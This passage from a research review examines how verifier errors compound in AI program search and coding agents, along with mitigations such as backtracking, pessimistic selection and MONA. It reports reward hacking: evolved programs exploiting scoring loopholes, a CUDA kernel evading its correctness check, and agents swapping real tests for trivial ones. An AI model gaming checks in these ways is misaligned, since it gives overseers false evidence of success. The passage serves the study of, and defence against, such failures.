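A flaw in the scoring program can widen the gap suddenly. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding system, to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. But they describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the set-up. For example, a problem may require a function that is never negative, while the scoring program checks only a finite list of points. A function that dips below zero between those points would pass.

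In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, Brown, He and colleagues (2025) report a different kind of loophole. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, to look for rules that pair up the members of two sets of mathematical objects. Some programs simply listed both sets and matched their items in order. These pairings are valid, but they give no insight into why the sets are the same size, which was the purpose of the search.

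In the best-known case, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves GPU kernels, in February 2025 and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary PyTorch code. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that an outside user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, this let a kernel avoid the correctness check. Sakana acknowledged the flaw in a statement that Hackster quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

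*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a similar failure late in a search. The evolved programs decided which parts of a text a language model should keep in a limited memory. The evaluator didn't check that a program kept the permitted number of items, and evolution exploited omissions of this kind twice. In one run, the best program at iteration 1,073 was legitimate, but the search later discarded it and, at iteration 1,264, produced one that gained its score by altering code that was supposed to be locked. The researchers reported the earlier program as their result. As with the lookup-table compiler, stopping sooner would have given a better program.

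*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. One user's search changed what the length of a list meant. Exploits remained common even though a language model had reviewed the experiments for known weaknesses before they started. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports unintentional reward hacking in AlphaEvolve runs. Neither paper measures how the frequency of reward hacking changes with the length of the search.

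### How a flaw spreads through an archive

Once a program exploits a flaw in the scoring, selection can spread that exploit to later programs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single program with an inflated score can be chosen so often as a parent, the program that new ones build on, that further search becomes almost meaningless.

An exploit can spread quickly under the selection rule that Hambardzumyan and colleagues used. The rule ranks N programs by score and picks the program with rank r as a parent with probability proportional to (N − r + 1)⁵. In a large archive, this is the same as drawing six programs at random and taking the best, because the density at position u in the ranking is 6u⁵, where u runs from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best. If 1% of the programs share an exploit that always ranks them first, all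 their offspring inherit it, and each generation replaces the last, then the exploit's share is 6% after one generation, 30% after two and 89% after three.

A genuine improvement that always ranked first would spread just as fast as an exploit, which is why the method works. If the scoring noise is fresh each time, a program's lucky score doesn't raise the scores of its offspring. Random scoring errors therefore waste effort without building up in the population, whereas a flaw in the scoring program helps every descendant that carries the exploit. Reusing the same validation data falls somewhere between the two, because a descendant that resembles its parent will probably benefit from the same easy examples.

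Selecting parents by rank at least limits the effect of absurdly high scores, because a program whose score is a hundred times too high gains no more than one that is slightly ahead of the rest. If the chance of becoming a parent were proportional to the score, one such program in an archive of 100 would immediately supply about half of all parents.

### Exploits that take dozens of steps

An agent can also produce an elaborate exploit in a single long run, without any outer loop. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of agent software and model on 20 large programming tasks, such as writing a C compiler or a working copy of the chat service Slack. Each combination attempted each task five times, for a total of 1,300 runs with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. Most tasks came with some visible tests, and a hidden verifier graded the result. No combination succeeded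 in more than 30% of its attempts.

A language-model judge then read the records of all the runs. It found at least one exploit-like action in 13.8% of them, and a deliberate attempt to bypass the verifier in the submitted work of 10.2% (132 runs). The share of runs with such a submission was 26% for GPT-5.5, 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Several attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers. After about 25 steps, it concluded that an honest solution was out of reach and worked out how to make the build process replace the project's tests with trivial ones. The model pursued this exploit deliberately. It can't have resulted from small scoring errors adding up, because no process verifier was choosing among the model's actions. Exploits also had a practical advantage, since attempting them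 used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same tasks.

None of the 132 bypasses earned any reward. Desai and colleagues credit their defences, but they count a bypass as caught whenever the run scored zero, which includes submissions that would have failed anyway. They had also attacked the tasks before release and fixed 12 exploits they found. The judge may have missed exploits that left no trace in the record, including any that also got past the verifier. The result shows that a carefully hardened verifier can withstand many elaborate attacks, but it may not hold for an ordinary test suite.

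Most failures had more ordinary causes than exploitation. Of the 526 failed runs that the researchers classified, 42% submitted faulty work, 31% ran out of time and 15% involved exploitation. In one run, 34,212 of the agent's own checks passed and none failed, but its program failed the official tests because those checks had wrongly accepted some invalid inputs. On SpecBench, a program like that would count towards the reward hacking gap.

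All of SWE-Marathon's tasks are long, so it can't show whether exploitation becomes more common as runs get longer. Its rates do suggest that an outer loop choosing among several runs might often encounter a bypass. If a model submits a bypass in 26% of its runs, ten independent runs have a 95% chance of including at least one. A loop that selects by a weak visible test would then keep the bypass whenever it outscored the legitimate attempts. The risk would vary greatly across tasks, because half of the tasks in Desai and colleagues' audit had no submitted bypass.

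## What stops verifier errors from compounding?

To limit compounding, an agent can backtrack from a bad choice, follow the verifier's scores less closely, check its work against better evidence, or keep later scores from influencing earlier choices. Each method requires extra computation or loses some of the benefit of selection. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from text generation, and much less from agents that act in an environment.

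### Erasing bad steps

Rohatgi and colleagues found that proportional sampling can drift further from its target with every step, as with the surplus of *a*s in the letter example. Their remedy is an algorithm called VGB, which can erase what it has written. It treats generation as a random walk on a tree. The root is the empty text, each branch adds one action, and the leaves are finished outputs. Each step of the walk works as follows:

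1. With probability 1/2, the walk stays where it is. (This ensures that it settles into stable long-run proportions.)
2. Otherwise, it gives each possible extension a weight, equal to the generator's probability for the new action times the verifier's value for the extended text. It also gives a weight to erasing the last action, equal to the verifier's value for the current text.
3. It makes one of these moves, with probability proportional to the weights.

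Proportional sampling uses the same weights for the extensions but never erases.

If the verifier's values are exact, the weight for erasing equals the total weight of the extensions, so the walk goes forwards and backwards equally often. In the letter example, the verifier adds a 10% bonus to any string that ends in *a*. This makes the walk more likely to write an *a*, but also more likely to erase it. When the walk moves on from a string that ends in *a*, it erases the *a* 51.2% of the time, compared with 48.8% for a final *b*.

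In the long run, these two effects cancel. The walk crosses each branch equally often in both directions. The share of time it spends at a finished output is proportional to the generator's probability for that output times the output's final score. Wrong values for unfinished text change how long the walk takes to settle, but not these proportions.

Backtracking also makes a late verifier useful. In the earlier example with zeros and ones, the verifier's scores came one step late, so they couldn't help choose the next digit. Under VGB, the same scores make the walk erase the last digit 65% of the time when it is a zero and 41% of the time when it is a one.

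Rohatgi and colleagues prove their main guarantee assuming that the estimated value of every unfinished output is within a fixed factor of the true value and that the final scores are exact. For outputs of length H, about H² steps are then enough to get the finished outputs as close to the target distribution as desired. The walk may stop at an unfinished output and have to restart, which can raise the total to about H³ steps, but a modified version needs only about H². For a 400-letter string, H² is 160,000, while proportional sampling takes 400 steps.

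They also prove a weaker result for a verifier whose error is small only on average over the outputs the target would produce. In that case, VGB still gives most of those outputs a probability not too far below the right one, but the limit on the number of steps grows with H⁵. If the final scores are also wrong, VGB can't reach the target exactly, but it still avoids amplifying the errors.

The researchers had a small language model complete sequences of matching brackets. Its training data contained mostly square brackets, and the test sequence began with 16 round ones. They compared VGB with best-of-n and proportional sampling, which chose among up to 32 candidates for each block of text. No setting of these methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. In another task, the model had to write English without the letter *e*, guided by a verifier that only checked whether the letter had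 appeared. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those written without backtracking. The gain on the Python test cases described earlier was less clear. VGB mostly needed more computation than the simpler methods, even though the researchers stopped each walk at its first finished output. The proof doesn't cover this shortcut.

VGB would be harder to use with an agent, because even a sandbox that restores files and processes can't undo an action such as a payment. The agent would also have to restore its history and its environment together. In Pakhomov and colleagues' database experiment, models did worse when the history didn't match the environment.

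Even with a perfect sandbox, H² for a 34-turn run is 1,156 moves, most of which need new calls to the generator and verifier. VGB also needs numerical scores that are comparable across early and late stages of a run, but Bhandari and colleagues' verifiers returned only a choice. A version that uses less compute could return to a saved state only after a clear failure, but the proof wouldn't apply to it.

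### Following the scores less closely

An agent that can't go back can still rely less on each score, as quantilizers do. HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, instead looks for the amount of selection at which the true reward peaks. It needs a sample of outputs that have both a verifier score and a true score.

Suppose an output's true quality equals its position in the verifier's ranking, from 0 to 1, except that the top 2% of outputs are worthless. Average quality is then 0.48 without selection, peaks at 0.74 with best-of-7, and is back at 0.48 with best-of-34. In general, if r(u) is the true reward at position u, the peak for best-of-n is where the average of

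r(u) × (1/n + log u)

over the selected outputs is zero. This is because 1/n + log u is the rate at which the log-probability of an output at u changes with n. If the curve has several peaks, as in the earlier counterexample to Khalaf and colleagues' theorem, solving this equation may find the wrong one.

HedgeTune can also tune gentler forms of selection. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), so a small λ makes the choice nearly random. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores are evenly distributed, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the generator is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score.

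These methods apply to single answers, and they need true scores, which are hard to get for agents. An action's true value is its effect on the whole run, and estimating that effect takes many continuations. It would be easier to choose one number of candidates, n, for whole runs by comparing results on held-out tests, much as Bhandari and colleagues compared four and eight.

Pessimistic selection limits how far the verifier can raise the probability of any output, on the assumption that rare, high-scoring outputs may be worse than they look. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, multiply each output's original probability by

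max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where β sets the strength of selection and λ is a cut-off that makes the multipliers average 1. The algorithm estimates λ from one batch of draws. It then goes through a second batch, accepts each output with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 1/32, it ignores the bottom 75% of outputs and makes the top one about eight times as likely, however many it draws.

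Huang and colleagues prove that pessimistic selection avoids a weakness of best-of-n. Let ε be the verifier's root-mean-square error on the generator's outputs. Best-of-n can fall short of a good answer by an amount that grows with √n × ε. Even with the best n, its worst-case shortfall is of order ε^(2/3), while pessimistic selection achieves order ε, which no method can improve on in general. With ε = 0.001, that is roughly 0.01 against 0.001, ignoring constants and how often the generator produces good answers. On GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, but pessimistic selection kept its gains. The user still has to tune β, because the right value depends on quantities they usually don't know.

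This guarantee also covers only single answers. If an agent used pessimistic selection at every turn, the limits for each turn would multiply together, as they do for quantilizers.

Weakening selection can also discard useful information. Wachi and colleagues tested a pessimistic method on answers that had already passed a safety filter. With one reward model, ordinary best-of-n picked an unsafe answer 9.1% of the time with one candidate and 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model and the same candidates, the rate at 256 was 6.8%, compared with 8.7% for the pessimistic method. The second reward model tended to rank safe answers higher, so following its rankings closely led to fewer unsafe picks.

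Two other methods have been tested over many steps of reasoning, though only in mathematics. *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) uses particle filtering, which develops N partial solutions in parallel. After each step, it draws N solutions from the current set, with replacement and with probability proportional to exp(score), and extends each one. A high-scoring solution may be copied several times, but a low-scoring one still has a chance to continue. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 MATH problems with a budget of 64 solutions. The beam search variant develops several separate groups of paths.

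| Generator | Best-of-n | Beam search variant | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 82.6 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

The gains for the Llama models are large, but the gains over beam search for the Qwen models could be due to chance. With caching, particle filtering generates about as much text as writing 64 complete solutions would. For an agent, particle filtering would also have to copy the environment each time it copied a partial run.

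Verifier errors compound much more slowly with particle filtering than with best-of-n, but they still compound. If the verifier gives one kind of solution an undeserved bonus of 0.1 at every step, that solution's weight is about 1.1 times too high after one step and 2.7 times too high after ten.

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of relying less on the verifier in beam search. The first was the random selection mentioned earlier, with probabilities based on the scores. It helped at all three levels of randomness they tried. More randomness was generally better on MATH, where the verifier made more mistakes, but not on GSM8K. The second was to finish each candidate once and have the same verifier score the complete solution. Using only this later score kept a valid candidate 1.7 percentage points more often on MATH, but giving it half the weight made selection slightly worse. Random selection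 did better on MATH and didn't require finishing all 64 candidates. Yu and colleagues measured only how often the search kept a valid candidate, so neither result shows that the search solved more problems.

### Getting better evidence

Weaker selection doesn't help the verifier recognise a fault, and asking the same model to look again often doesn't either. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, tested this on 500 real software bugs with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. After submitting a fix, the agent reviewed it up to three times. It could read the code, run tests and make changes, but between 78% and 85% of the reviews changed no code, even though most of the fixes were wrong. With these reviews, the agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs, compared with 37.8% for a single attempt that took less than a quarter as many steps.

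Using several verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each verifier accepts 20% of bad work. If their mistakes are independent, three verifiers will all accept only 0.8% of bad work. But if half of each verifier's mistakes come from a blind spot they all share, all three will accept about 10%, and adding more verifiers barely lowers that figure. Search makes this worse, because the bad work that survives is mostly in the blind spot.

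Averaging several verifiers' scores can increase the effect of a bias they share. In the earlier example of a small bias hidden by noise, the candidate it favoured won 53% of the time. Averaging 25 such verifiers cancels most of the noise but none of the bias, which raises that candidate's win rate to 64%. A verifier from another company may have the same bias, since Andrade and colleagues found agreement bias in many families of models.

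A stronger verifier can help a great deal, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Kang and colleagues' experiments. But a verifier far better than the generator may cost enough that it makes more sense to let it do the task itself.

Running code can supply evidence that rereading it would not. Mohsin and colleagues had the agent write a test that reproduced the bug, and required the test to fail on the code without the fix and pass with it. If the test passed both times, it had not exercised the bug, so the fix scored zero and the search stopped looking in that part of the code. A fix scored highest if the project's existing tests also passed and the new test ran the changed lines. Combined with a search over different locations and approaches, this scoring fixed 52.8% of the bugs in 48% as many steps as eight ordinary attempts, which fixed 46.8%. Without the comparison between fixed and unfixed code, the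 method fixed only 47.4%, so the comparison seems to account for most of the gain.

This kind of test can still reflect the agent's misunderstanding of the task. In the merging task, a check that looked for the labels a, b and c would have failed before the agent wrote its script and passed afterwards. To catch that mistake, the check has to come from the task's instructions or from someone who interpreted them independently.

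Training can make verifiers better at writing such tests. Mohsin and colleagues rewarded a model for tests that rejected faulty versions of a fix. Replacing only the original verifier with the trained one raised the success rate on 270 bugs left out of training from 31.9% to 36.5%. But the trained verifier was weaker against unfamiliar errors, rejecting 74% of faulty fixes that other systems had produced naturally, compared with 91% of those made in the same ways as its training examples. A search that keeps proposing fixes until one passes would probably find more of the errors the verifier misses.

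Hidden checks prevent the agent from writing its code to fit them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' research agents kept improving for 72 hours when the evaluation data was fixed and hidden. But a search that chooses versions by a hidden score still selects for whatever that score overrates. A check that neither the agent nor the search uses until the end avoids this problem. It can reject the finished work or show that an earlier version was better, but it comes too late to guide the run. Somebody also has to write it, and repeatedly choosing among runs by its results gradually turns it into another verifier to exploit.

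### Judging steps without later scores

Some exploits need early steps that raise the score only later. A verifier trained on final test results may learn to favour finding the file of expected outputs, because that step leads to high scores. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, that removes this incentive. The agent learns from each action's immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't affect the training signal for that action.

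The agent can still learn to make plans, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing from an obscure early step that sets up a later exploit, though an action that fools the overseer immediately still earns approval. *MONA* describes this tradeoff as reducing multi-step reward hacking but leaving single-step hacking, which is easier to deal with.

The same principle might help when the weights are fixed. A harness could have a supervisor judge each proposed action by its likely contribution to the task, without seeing the scores that later steps received. If the supervisor judged that neither finding nor reading the file would help with the task, this would remove most of the advantage that step-level selection gives the three-step exploit described earlier.

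Bhandari and colleagues' verifiers already worked roughly like this, which may be one reason their agents cheated so little. The change would matter more for tree search, which often rates an early step by the scores of later ones, and for critics trained on final results.

There are two reasons to expect a smaller benefit at run time than in training. First, MONA shapes what the generator learns to propose, whereas selection can only choose among proposals, so a generator that already pursues exploits will keep proposing them. Second, the supervisor's foresight can be wrong. In the mteb-retrieve run, the verifier approved the shortcut without relying on any later score. A supervisor may also reject an unusual but honest step because it fails to recognize the step's purpose.

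### Using the verifier at fewer turns

An agent could also consult the verifier at only a few turns and otherwise run the generator's first proposal. This is untested, but the earlier arithmetic gives some idea of its effect. Using best-of-8 at five turns instead of 34 lowers the limit on selection pressure from 41 nats to 6. The three-part exploit in the earlier table would succeed about 2.7% of the time instead of 49%. The agent would also make far fewer calls to the generator and verifier.

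Honest work that depends on several unlikely steps would suffer in the same way. If Qwen3.6's gain of 7.7 percentage points was spread evenly over its 34 turns, five turns chosen at random would keep only about 1.1 points. The proposal is therefore worthwhile only if most of the gain comes from a few turns that the harness can recognise in advance. Good candidates are turns just before an action that can't be undone, after a failed test, or where the proposed actions differ in substance.

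Researchers could find out which kinds of turn benefit from the verifier by saving the agent's state at many turns, continuing several times from each with and without one use of the verifier, and comparing the success rates. They would then have to test the resulting rule for when to use the verifier on complete runs, because skipping it at one turn changes the situations the agent meets later.
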